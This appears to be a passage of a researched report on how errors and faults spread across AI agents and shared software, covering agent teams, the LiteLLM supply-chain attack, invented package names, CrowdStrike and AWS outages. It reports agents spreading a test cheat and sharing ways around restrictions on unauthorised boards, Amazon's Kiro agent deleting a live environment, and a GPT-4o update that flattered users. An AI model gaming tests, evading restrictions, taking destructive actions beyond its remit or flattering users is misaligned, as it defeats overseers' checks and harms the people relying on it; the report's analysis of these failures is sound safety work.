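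Acceptance of the false beliefs stayed high even when the honest agents published nothing, so the promoters' own articles and messages were enough to convince most of them. Much of the effect may therefore come from a shared source that every agent could search, rather than from a cascade in which agents repeated the beliefs to one another.

*When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) found in experiments that honest agents could keep relaying false evidence after the agent that introduced it had left. In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026), facts that models had made up spread further when the best-connected agents were the less reliable ones. But errors do not always spread intact. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that ideas often lost much of their content over several retellings because each agent reworded them.

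### What happens to errors in a team

A firm might hope that a team of agents will catch errors that a single agent misses. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, using nine models and six sets of tasks. Every arrangement had the same total reasoning budget.

In an independent team, agents work separately and their answers are combined without being compared. In a decentralised team, agents discuss their answers with one another. In a centralised team, a lead agent assigns the work and checks the results. A hybrid team also has a lead agent but allows some direct discussion between agents.

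| Arrangement | Error amplification | Tasks completed | Failures relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |

The factor of 17.2 is an estimate, based on the agents' logs, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. It does not mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers. Independent agents do not exchange messages, so their errors go straight into the joint answer without spreading between agents. The effect on results was much smaller. The last column, calculated from the average completion rates, runs from 0.98 to 1.18, while Kim, Gu and colleagues put the increase in failures at about 1.1 to 1.3 times. Once they allowed for other features of the teams, the amplification factor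 alone did not predict success.

Checking reduced factual errors by an average of 22.7% in the three kinds of team where agents checked one another or a lead agent checked them, while these errors rose by 4.6% in independent teams. Whether teams did better than single agents depended on the task. Centralised teams did 80.8% better at financial analysis, which divides easily into separate parts, but all four kinds of team did 39% to 70% worse in a planning game where each step depended on the one before.

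### Checkers that miss the same errors

Suppose that without checks, each wrong order, note or script in the lamp shop leads to four more on average (m = 4). A checker that catches 60% of errors reduces m to 1.6, which is still above 1. A second checker that also catches 60% reduces m further only if it catches some errors that the first misses.

| Checks | Errors that get through | m | New errors in the fifth generation |
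|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 4 | 1,024 |
| One checker | 40% | 1.6 | 10 |
| Two, independent | 16% | 0.64 | 0.1 |
| Two, correlation of 0.5 | 28% | 1.12 | 1.8 |
| Two that miss the same errors | 40% | 1.6 | 10 |

If the two checkers miss errors independently, one initial error leads to a total of about 2.8 errors, including itself. If both miss the same errors, the second checker adds nothing, and the error keeps spreading. To bring m below 1, the second checker has to catch more than 37.5% of what the first missed, so the correlation between their misses must be below 0.375. The average correlation among Kohli's nine models was 0.39 on a different kind of task, so a realistic degree of similarity between checkers could determine whether an error dies out.

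Using a different model for the second checker may help, but judge models favour answers that resemble their own. Giving the second checker different evidence may matter more. If both checkers rely on the note about units, they will approve the order whichever models they run on, but if one opens the price list, it can find the error even if both are copies of the same model. *When Truth Is Distributed* likewise recommends separating first-hand evidence from repetition. Three agents that report the same unit after reading the same note provide only one piece of evidence.

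### Stopping an error before others build on it

Checking agents' messages for errors stops those errors from spreading only if the check can also block them. Xie and colleagues built a filter that splits each message into single claims, compares them with claims it has already confirmed, and sends contradictory ones back to the agent that wrote them. The fastest version of the filter kept planted errors out of the final result in 89% of runs, compared with 32% when agents reviewed their own messages. The strictest version reached 94% but used 2.7 times as many tokens as the fastest. When the filter could detect errors but not block them, the errors stayed out of the final result in only 3% of runs, about the same as with no filter.

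Agents that object to an error may be unable to stop it from spreading. The technology site tbreak describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which a cheat spread through a shared library and helped agents clear the last 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents warned others, filed complaints or refused to take part, but they had no tools to stop the cheat.

Warnings work better before an approval than after it. When Vaid had an honest agent use the team chat to name the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents still cheated if the copied program had no label, but 82% did if it was marked as accepted. In the 256-agent networks, where programs had no labels, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% with warnings and 30% without. The lamp shop's agents should therefore hear about the cartons before the checker approves the order.

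Limiting connections between agents also helps contain errors. Xie and colleagues tested two frameworks in which a lead agent connects the workers and can filter out their mistakes. An error planted in a worker affected only 10% to 16% of the team, but one planted in the lead agent affected everyone. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that ideas spread much less when the first agent could contact only one teammate. Adding a short warning to each agent's instructions made the agents almost immune.

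Starting a new agent can also stop an error from spreading. Of Vaid's agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose first problem came with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. A new agent would help less in the lamp shop, where the mistake is in the notes.

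### Agents in different companies

Agents in laboratory teams can copy each other's errors more easily than agents in separate companies can. Vaid's agents mostly ran on one model, worked on the same problem and could read each other's programs. A wholesaler's agent sees an order for 1,000 lamps but not the misread note that led to it, so it cannot copy the misreading. But its only evidence of the error is that the shop usually orders ten. A credit limit or a maximum order size could stop the order without a model having to judge it. The shop also has a chance to cancel before the lamps arrive, although an automatic payment may go through at once.

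Companies do share other channels, such as the public web. Yu and colleagues describe a 2026 investigation into paid services that posted many articles online about a smart wristband that does not exist. Several AI assistants then recommended the wristband. They drew on the same false articles, so they could make the same error without any contact with one another.

Some connections between agents are unintended. Wu and colleagues found that, in one widely used setup, containers meant to keep test runs apart could exchange data over a default network. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) expects real-world interactions between agents to increase soon, but describes a lot of uncertainty about what they will look like at scale.

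The clearest case outside an experiment comes from OpenAI, whose agents, working on separate tasks, used unauthorised message boards to share answers and ways around restrictions. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that agents were unlikely to find such a board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Some of the apparent spread may therefore be many similar agents arriving at the same behaviour independently.

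## The LiteLLM compromise and other faults in shared software

Agents that never communicate can still fail together if they run on the same software. Developers build most programs from packages, which are bundles of reusable code, and usually download them from public registries. One bad package can therefore reach thousands of firms in a few hours, whichever models they use.

### One library beneath many providers

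LiteLLM is an open-source package that passes an application's requests to language models. Providers expect requests in different formats, so LiteLLM lets a developer write them all in OpenAI's format and send them to any of more than 100 models. FutureSearch, which sells AI research agents, says in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that it uses LiteLLM to balance quality, speed and cost across many providers. Some firms run LiteLLM as a gateway, a server that all their model requests pass through. The cloud security company Wiz notes in *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* that such a gateway can hold a firm's access keys for every provider the firm uses.

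A firm might buy both Claude and GPT so that one can stand in for the other. If it uses LiteLLM as the gateway to both, a LiteLLM release that cut off long replies would corrupt the work of both. Many firms also use LiteLLM without having chosen it, because another package needs it. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* counted 2,337 packages that list it as a requirement on PyPI, the main public registry for Python code. Developers and automated systems install LiteLLM 15 to 20 million times a week, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026).

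### The compromise of March 2026

On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI. They had already compromised Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's build system used, and through it they got the credential they needed. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, names three causes. The build system did not specify which version of Trivy to use, it stored long-lived publishing credentials, and it ran every step in one shared environment. The scanner could therefore read credentials it did not need.

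The malicious code searched each machine for passwords, cloud credentials, database settings and cryptocurrency keys, and sent them to the attackers, according to the official advisory, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026). The Hacker News (2026) reports that it also looked for access keys to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

A bug in the attackers' code led to its discovery. FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) reproduces the investigation by Callum McMahon, one of the company's engineers. At 10:58 UTC, a plugin in McMahon's AI coding tool, Cursor, downloaded LiteLLM. The bug made the malicious code start copies of itself until about 11,000 processes overwhelmed the laptop. McMahon restarted it and asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to find the cause. The agent first attributed the problem to a runaway Claude Code session and wrote that the suspicious commands were not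 malware. McMahon kept asking, and 27 minutes into the investigation the agent found the malicious file. McMahon emailed PyPI at 11:58.

PyPI then quarantined LiteLLM, which stopped the downloads, but accounts differ on when. The first upload was at 10:39. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) puts the quarantine about 40 minutes later, FutureSearch puts it at 11:25, and PyPI puts it 2 hours and 32 minutes after the upload, just after 13:10. PyPI's figure is more credible because McMahon could still download a fresh copy of the bad version at 11:58. PyPI also says it received its first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, which matches the time of McMahon's email.

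The estimated scale depends on the period counted. FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads of the two versions in its 46-minute window, while PyPI counted more than 119,000 in the whole period. Both figures count downloads rather than firms, and an automated build system may download the same package many times a day.

Exposure depended largely on whether developers had pinned LiteLLM, meaning they had specified the exact version to install. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetched the newest version. Of the packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88% would have accepted a compromised version. LiteLLM's official server image used pinned packages and was safe. FutureSearch's main project also had a safe version, but the Cursor plugin fetched the newest one anyway. When McMahon reopened Cursor after the clean-up, the malicious package ran again.

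Accidental faults can spread the same way. If LiteLLM's developers had published a release with a serious bug, the same systems would have installed it at the same rate, and people might have taken longer to notice it.

LiteLLM replaced its credentials, hired Google's Mandiant team to investigate and paused releases until 30 March.

### Presence, exposure and harm

The widely repeated figure that LiteLLM was in 36% of cloud environments comes from Wiz's *Three’s a Crowd* (2026), which attributes it to the company's own data without giving a sample size. Wiz's later *Cloud Threat Highlights* (2026) describes it as "over a third of the cloud environments we monitor", so the figure does not cover all companies. It also includes every version of LiteLLM, so it counts firms that had pinned an old version and were in no danger from the March releases.

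An August analysis by the security firm CloudSEK gives a closer measure of exposure. It linked about 434,000 files, which CloudSEK believes the attackers captured, to more than 2,500 organisations, including Nvidia, Siemens and FedEx. The Hacker News stresses that this is "not a victim count", because a stolen password does little harm until somebody uses it. The total is hard for others to check because CloudSEK obtained the files from confidential sources.

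Confirmed harm is much narrower. Mercor, which supplies training data to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, told Fortune (2026) that it had suffered a breach linked to LiteLLM that may have exposed company and user data. Attackers also took about 91.7 gigabytes of compressed data from a European Commission cloud account, but The Hacker News reports that they got in through Trivy, not LiteLLM. The most widespread attack of this kind in early 2026 was on axios, a general-purpose package rather than AI software. Wiz found that it affected more than twice as many Wiz customers as any single attack by the group behind the LiteLLM releases, although the axios attackers did less with the access they gained.

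The confirmed harm at Mercor was a data breach, which didn't require any agent to act wrongly. The case is still good evidence about cascades, because credentials stolen from Trivy's users gave access to LiteLLM, and LiteLLM's release then exposed its own users' credentials. It also shows that recovery can be slow. PyPI stopped the downloads within hours, but each organisation had to find and replace its own stolen credentials, and TechRadar reported that some still worked nearly five months later.

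### Packages that coding agents invent

Coding agents sometimes ask for packages that do not exist but have plausible names, a second shared fault that requires no break-in at a supplier. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a program that used a real package, @opentelemetry/auto-instrumentations-node, and an invented one, @opentelemetry/auto.

When an agent invents a package name, the installation normally fails and the agent can look for the right name. But anyone can register most unused names for free on PyPI or on npm, its JavaScript counterpart, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads. If an attacker has registered the invented name, the installation succeeds and runs the attacker's code, and the agent gets no error message to prompt a correction.

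In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) made the first large measurement of how often models invent package names, using 576,000 pieces of code from 16 models. According to the software security company Socket, 19.7% of the packages the models recommended did not exist. The average was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for downloadable ones. When the researchers reran a sample of 500 prompts ten times, 43% of the invented names came back every time, as IT Brew (2025) reports. An attacker can therefore find names worth registering by asking a model ordinary programming questions.

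Newer leading models have improved little on the best results from 2024. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the original prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages the models mentioned did not exist. DeepSeek, the only downloadable model of the five, did about as well as the others. Small models remain much worse. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), eight models, some of them very small, invented about 25% of the Python packages they recommended. Letting them retrieve relevant information first cut this to 11.5%.

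The overlap between models matters more for correlated failures than the average rate does. All five of Churilov's models invented the same 104 names. These are less than 5% of the 2,282 distinct names, but Churilov's counts imply that they account for 42% of all the invented mentions. Models from different companies share these errors, much as the anti-missile programs shared the circle mistake, so switching provider does not avoid them. On average, each shared name appeared once in about 7,700 answers. If coding agents handled 10 million similar requests in a day, each name would come up about 1,300 times on average, among users of every provider.

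Few of the invented names have led to known attacks so far. Only 25 of the 2,282 names, about 1%, were registered within roughly six months, and Churilov found evidence of malware in one. Some of those who registered them may be researchers trying to keep attackers away. The registries also block certain names, and four of the 104 belong to an organisation that controls who can use them. Churilov accidentally published the list of shared names in April 2026, which tested whether publicity attracts attackers. The publicity had no detectable effect, but the sample was only large enough to detect a rise from about 1% to more than 10%. More worryingly, the models still suggested at least 23 names that had once been used for malware.

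Churilov did not test agents that can search a registry before installing a package. Such agents would probably make fewer of these errors, but checking that a package exists is not enough. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the wrong names that small models produced were already on PyPI, as low-quality packages or lookalikes, and therefore adds a second check after the existence test.

### Flaws in software that is already running

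Software that is already running becomes dangerous when somebody finds a flaw in it. Wiz reports that the number of newly disclosed flaws it highlighted to customers roughly doubled from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, which fits a wider trend of people using AI to find and exploit flaws faster. A public fix protects those who install it but also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw.

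If researchers found a critical flaw in a programming language that runs much of the web, and word leaked early, attackers with AI might move faster than websites could update. Some owners might limit access to their sites until they had installed the fix, and these precautions alone could disrupt many unrelated services at once. A first week without reported attacks would be encouraging but not conclusive, because quiet intrusions can take much longer to discover.

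### Updating quickly and updating in stages

LiteLLM's users were safer in March if they waited to update, but waiting is riskier when the installed version has a known flaw. Pinning a package to one version keeps out bad releases but also keeps old flaws in place. Wiz counted four security problems in LiteLLM in the first half of 2026, including a flaw that attackers were already exploiting. A firm that pinned a version in February and never updated it would have escaped the March releases but could have remained open to the other problems.

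A middle course is to install new releases only after a delay, often called a cooldown. PyPI gives three days as an example, and Wiz suggests 24 hours because the registries now remove most malicious packages within that time. Either delay would have kept out the bad LiteLLM versions. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 releases is malicious and that someone always detects it within a day. Suppose also that 1 in 100 releases fixes a flaw through which attackers have a 1% chance per day of breaking in. A firm that installs every release immediately then has a 1 in 10,000 risk per release from malicious code. A firm that waits a day avoids that risk but has an equal one from flaws it has not yet fixed.

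The firm's risk falls to one in a million if it installs security fixes at once and delays everything else, provided that attackers do not disguise malicious releases as fixes. Two common update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, exempt security updates from the delay by default, according to PyPI. Speed matters even more in an emergency. If an unfixed flaw carried a 5% daily risk of a break-in, delaying the fix by a day would be 500 times as dangerous as the malicious code the delay was meant to avoid.

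Cooldowns also work less well if everyone uses the same delay. McMahon found the LiteLLM malware because it ran on his laptop. If every firm had waited exactly 24 hours, automated scans and security researchers would have had to find it, and anything they missed would have reached all the firms on the same day. Varied delays are safer. If 1,000 firms spread their installations evenly over a week and the first users find a fault by the end of the first day, only about 143 firms install it. But a security fix installed on the same schedule would leave the other 857 exposed after the first day. A vendor that controls its own updates can similarly stage a release, sending it to a small share of machines first.

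Staged rollouts help most with faults that are easy to see. The LiteLLM malware might have run unnoticed for much longer without the bug that crashed McMahon's laptop. Staged rollouts also help less against theft than against crashes, because one machine in the first group may hold credentials for the whole company.

Signing addresses a different problem by letting users check whether a package comes from its developers. The attackers uploaded the March releases outside LiteLLM's normal release process, so a check of where the releases came from could have exposed them. PyPI recommends Trusted Publishers, a system that replaces permanent publishing passwords with short-lived credentials tied to an approved build process. LiteLLM has adopted it and, since 15 November, has signed its releases without a stored key that an attacker could steal. Trusted Publishers might not have prevented the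 attack, although FutureSearch argued that it would have. The compromised scanner ran inside LiteLLM's own build system, and Wiz reports that the same group later stole short-lived credentials from build machines' memory. Signing also doesn't protect against accidental bugs, or against a package published under an invented name and correctly signed by the name's owner.

Limiting permissions helps against all these faults because nobody has to recognise them first. Dholakia and Jaff are separating LiteLLM's tests, security scans and publishing so that a compromised scanner can no longer reach the publishing credentials. Firms can likewise have coding agents install packages in an isolated environment that contains no passwords. McMahon's laptop held cloud credentials, database passwords and keys to other machines, and a plugin that needed few of them could reach them all. A gateway is harder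 to protect this way because it needs the providers' keys to work, but a firm can still set spending limits on those keys and replace them often.

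## The CrowdStrike outage and recent cloud outages

The outage that the security company CrowdStrike caused in July 2024 is one of the best-measured examples of a shared fault, although it involved no AI agent, because CrowdStrike and Microsoft reported how the defect got past the tests and how many machines it crashed. Amazon and Microsoft have since described large outages of their own, and an AI agent may have caused a smaller one at Amazon.

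### One field too many

CrowdStrike's Falcon program watches for attacks on the computers of businesses and governments. It runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so a serious error there crashes the whole computer. To keep up with attackers, CrowdStrike sends Falcon small files of search patterns, often several times a day.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a version of Falcon released in February 2024. That version introduced a type of pattern for detecting attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. The definition of this type listed 21 fields, but Falcon supplied values for only 20. This did no harm for months because every pattern had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard matches anything, so Falcon never tried to read the missing value. On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out a pattern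 that required a real comparison in the 21st field. Falcon tried to read a 21st value from the list of 20, which crashed Windows.

Several ordinary checks could have prevented the outage. Falcon did not check the length of the list before reading from it, and the tool that builds Falcon did not compare the two counts. All 12 automated test cases used the wildcard. A validation program examined the new patterns, but it was also built on the assumption that Falcon would supply 21 values. The lamp shop's checking agent failed in a similar way when it compared the order with a mistaken note and approved it. CrowdStrike also did not test each new pattern in the part of Falcon that would read it, or release the update in stages.

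Falcon had also passed Microsoft's certification tests. Those tests cover each new version of the program, along with the pattern files current at the time. CrowdStrike classes the files as configuration data, so later ones reach customers without a new certification. An AI provider leaves a similar gap if it tests a model thoroughly and then changes its settings or instructions.

### A quick withdrawal and a slow repair

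According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) put this at less than 1% of all Windows machines and said the disruption was wide because many CrowdStrike customers run critical services. Macs and Linux machines were safe because they do not use that file, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*, so a firm that ran some of its servers on Linux did not lose those servers.

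Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it, but a computer that had already crashed usually crashed again on restarting, before it could download a correction. GeekWire reported that someone had to start it in safe mode and delete the file. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* notes that staff had to do this on each computer unless they could automate it. If each repair took 15 minutes, 8.5 million repairs would take about 2.1 million hours, or more than 1,000 working years. By 29 July, ten days after the release, about 99% of Falcon's Windows installations were back online.

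The insurance company Parametrix estimated that the outage cost Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft $5.4 billion in direct losses, including $1.94 billion in health care and $1.15 billion in banking. These figures come from a model of the companies' dependence on CrowdStrike, so they are less certain than the count of machines. They also leave out smaller companies and most losses outside the United States.

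Recovery times varied as much within sectors as between them. TechTarget reported that airlines, hospitals and government agencies were still dealing with the effects the following week. Yet researchers at the University of California San Diego, who had been scanning American hospitals' networks, later found that most of the affected services came back within six hours. Most large American airlines recovered over the weekend, but Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Its crew-assignment software could not keep up with the number of changes even after its computers worked again. Delta told investors that the disruption cost it about $380 million in revenue and $170 million in extra expenses. CrowdStrike disputed that it was responsible for losses on that scale, and said other airlines had recovered much faster.

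### How two automated processes emptied an address record

In October 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), the biggest cloud company, had the same trouble with accumulated work as Delta, but on a larger scale. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the disruption in its Northern Virginia region. DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services use. Programs find it through the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into servers' numerical addresses.

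An automated component called the Planner regularly produces a plan listing the servers that DynamoDB's name should point to. Three copies of a second component, the Enactor, apply these plans from separate data-centre zones. Shortly before midnight Pacific time on 19 October, one Enactor was unusually delayed in applying an old plan. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in force, but that check was out of date by the time it reached DynamoDB's main address. Meanwhile, another Enactor had finished applying a much newer plan and begun to delete old ones. The delayed Enactor overwrote the new plan with its old one, which the other Enactor then deleted as obsolete. This removed every address for DynamoDB in the region and left the records in a state that no Enactor could repair.

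AWS had three Enactors so that the system would survive the loss of one. All three ran the same program, and the failure came from an interaction between two of them. Extra copies of a component create new ways for the copies to interfere with one another, a limit of redundancy that Geer and colleagues did not stress in 2003. Firms that run several agents on the same files or accounts face the same hazard, even if each agent follows its instructions.

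Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could still use those copies, although updates to and from Virginia lagged. But customers of Redshift, an AWS data-analysis service, had trouble logging in from every region with one common kind of account, because Redshift looked up user groups through a service in Virginia. AWS's support site moved to another region as planned, but a subsystem there gave invalid answers and shut out legitimate users, who could not open support cases during the outage.

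### Backlogs after the repair

Engineers found the empty record within 50 minutes and restored it after 2 hours and 37 minutes. The whole disruption lasted about 14 and a half hours, so more than four-fifths of it came after they had repaired the original fault.

Servers that were already running stayed healthy, but customers could not start new ones. AWS's control software holds a temporary lease on each physical server, and renewing those leases depended on DynamoDB. When DynamoDB came back, the software tried to renew so many expired leases at once that each attempt timed out and rejoined the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this, so engineers experimented carefully for almost two hours before they limited incoming requests and restarted the software in stages.

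That led to another backlog. New servers started without working network connections because the system that distributes network settings had fallen behind. Automated health checks then marked healthy equipment as faulty, repeatedly removing it from service and putting it back. At 9:36 a.m., engineers turned off the automatic removal, which had been taking away capacity that customers needed.

A simple calculation shows why a short interruption can have such a long tail. If a system normally uses a share u of its capacity, and all work waits during an interruption of length T, the time to clear the backlog afterwards is

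T × u/(1 − u)

After an interruption of 2 hours and 37 minutes, a system that normally runs at half its capacity needs the same amount of time again to clear the backlog. A system that runs at 80% needs about 10 hours, and one that runs at 90% needs almost 24. Timeouts lengthen the recovery because the system has to repeat some of its work. Agents that retry a failed request immediately would add to the load in the same way. A firm can limit this by making each agent wait longer after every failure and varying the waits randomly, so that thousands of agents do not retry at the same moment.

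AWS's remedies include a cap on how much capacity the health checks can remove. Like a maximum order size in trading, such a cap limits the damage even from errors nobody foresaw.

### The dispute over Kiro

Two months later, AWS had a much smaller outage involving one of its own coding agents. The Financial Times reported that in mid-December 2025, engineers let the agent, Kiro, make changes to a system that customers used, and that it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours, according to The Standard's summary of the report. The Decoder relays that employees also described a second incident, involving the coding assistant Amazon Q Developer. One senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

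Amazon rejected this account. It attributed the December disruption to user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, which could have caused the same problem with any developer tool or a manual change. The disruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend, in one of AWS's 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

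The two versions conflict less than their tone suggests. In its statement, Amazon does not address whether Kiro chose to delete the environment. In the Financial Times article, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, Amazon says that Kiro asks for authorisation by default but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Employees told the paper that the company gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people operating them, and that in both cases the engineers made changes without the normally required approval from a second person. Amazon also told the paper that the second incident had not affected a customer-facing service, so an internal incident may well have happened.

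The deletion happened because the agent chose it and its permissions allowed it. Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have done equal damage. But excessive permissions are riskier to give to an agent that considers deleting a live system a reasonable repair than to an operator who rarely considers it. Amazon's own remedies include mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which again has a person check the decision before it takes effect. The outage attributed to Kiro affected a single reporting tool, whereas the October outage, which involved no agent, disrupted dozens of services and took ChatGPT offline.

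### The outages of 11 to 17 November 2026

A year later, a run of failures at large organisations raised the question of whether they could all have the same cause. The largest was at Microsoft, which in July 2026 had updated the gateway servers that connect users to Outlook and related services. Under heavy load, a defect in the update made tasks on a server compete for the same resource until the server ran out of memory and processing power. In *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, Constantin (2026) explains that the defect was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, while the company's load tests had focused on weaker ones.

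According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), three conditions had to coincide to trigger the defect: maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams meeting service had moved to the same gateways, and North American traffic was at its peak. The company considers this combination normal when the defect is absent. When a server stopped responding, automated systems sent its traffic to healthy servers, which then failed too. Within two hours, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive.

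Constantin puts the initial loss of capacity at nearly 14%. If 100 servers share the traffic equally and 14 fail, each of the others has to carry 16% more. If each can handle 25% more than usual, rerouting keeps the service running through six further failures. A seventh pushes all the remaining servers over their limit, and rerouting then spreads the failure. Extra traffic from Teams would overload the servers after fewer failures.

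The Straits Times' *Microsoft bug undetected since July triggered worldwide outage* (2026) reports that scattered servers had been failing for about 15 hours before Microsoft realised it had a wider problem, and that the company needed another 15 hours to start deploying a fix. The first failures began on the evening of 11 November, New York time, which may explain why some accounts date the outage to the 11th. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* dates the main impact from 16:20 UTC on the 12th to 16:10 UTC the next day.

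On 13 November, a network fault spread across 17 of the 22 American centres that control aircraft between airports, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours. The head of the FAA blamed a badly installed router combined with a flaw in a fibre-optic line, according to MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026). L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router. It said that moving a circuit from copper to fibre made the problem worse and that the system then flooded itself with messages, according to Hanson's *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (2026). L3Harris's account places part of the responsibility on the manufacturer rather than the installer, but both accounts describe a local change that disrupted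 most of a national network.

The Associated Press report *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) lists several more outages. On 16 November, a system outage delayed United Airlines flights, and a software bug at JPMorgan Chase held up payments. On 17 November, Apple, the hotel company Marriott and the National Security Agency all had disruptions. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the failures were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft ruled out AI and agents as a cause of its outage.

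The chance of seven unrelated failures in one week depends on how often such failures usually happen, which nobody has measured well. If they happened independently at an average of one a week, about 0.4% of years would include a calendar week with seven or more. At an average of two a week, about 21% of years would. Reporters also look harder for outages after a big one. Trouble signing in to Marriott's website would probably have received little attention in an ordinary week.

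Hurried patching could link some of these failures even if they share no defect. In October, researchers using AI found serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and organisations rushed to install the fixes. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that after this patching some NSA systems did "not come back up". The NSA referred only to scheduled maintenance, which is compatible with that explanation. If 1,000 organisations each have a 1 in 500 chance of breaking something when they install a fix, an average of two will. Those two failures may be months apart if organisations install the fix at their own pace, but they come in the same week if everyone hurries, and skipped tests may add more.

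This explanation does not account for every failure. Microsoft's defect dated from July, well before the PHP alert, and the FAA's trouble came from network equipment. Apple blamed an internal update and JPMorgan a software bug, but neither linked its problem to a security fix. American authorities did not urge organisations to patch a Java flaw, also found with AI assistance, until 17 November, too late to explain most of the earlier failures. The NSA case is the only one that an official has attributed to patching.

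### Outages and silent faults at model providers

Model providers also have outages, which can affect many models at once. IsAIDownNow's *Anthropic API problems on 23 November 2026* (2026) records 78 minutes of errors across Claude models from Fable 5.2 to the small Haiku 5.5, in the chat service, the coding agent and the interface that other companies' products use. Anthropic announced a fix after 18 minutes. Four days earlier, IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 19 November 2026* (2026) recorded 23 minutes of errors on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Both incidents appear from the site's data to have affected only some users. Still, switching agents from one Claude model to another would have given a firm poor protection on 23 November.

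Agents that keep running but work badly are harder to detect than agents that stop, and a short stop does limited harm if staff can take over. On 5 August 2025, Anthropic's systems began to send some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs, which made the answers worse. This affected 0.8% of requests at first, but after a routine change in how the company distributed traffic, the share reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began, compared with 78 minutes for CrowdStrike. Two other bugs overlapped with this one and made the problem harder to diagnose. Anthropic said its tests had missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

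CrowdStrike's file also had to reach each computer before it could do damage, so machines that were offline that night were unaffected. A hosted model runs on the provider's servers, so when the provider changes those servers, any customer's next request can go to the new version without the customer installing anything. Many providers let business customers keep a dated version of a model, which protects them from changes in behavior when a new model is released. This wouldn't have protected them from Anthropic's routing fault, because the model itself had not changed.

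Errors by AI agents can be harder to repair than the CrowdStrike crashes. Every crashed Windows machine needed the same correction, and staff could see which machines had crashed. If an agent wrongly rejects 1% of refund requests for a month, the provider can restore the model in minutes, but the shop still has to find the wrong rejections among thousands of valid decisions, and some customers will have given up.

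### Staged release, rollback and fallback suppliers

After the outage, CrowdStrike began releasing its pattern files in stages, waiting between one group of machines and the next, and gave customers more control over when they receive the files. If it had sent the July file to a random 1% of the machines first and waited an hour, about 85,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

Microsoft had also tested its July update in a laboratory and released it in stages, but the defect appeared only under a particular combination of load and lost capacity, which did not occur for more than three months. Staging would also catch a crash much sooner than a small decline in judgement. If an update raised an agent's rate of wrong decisions from 2% to 3%, someone would have to review about 3,800 decisions from before the update and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting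 the change at the usual 5% significance level. A shop that reviews 50 decisions a day would need 76 days to review the second group. If 1,000 such shops pooled their reviews, they would need less than two hours. Providers therefore need reports from their customers, and a waiting period measured only in hours may give false assurance.

Trials and automated tests can also miss faults. In April 2025, OpenAI tried an update to GPT-4o on a small share of ChatGPT users, and the results of both this trial and its automated tests looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update anyway. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after completing the release.

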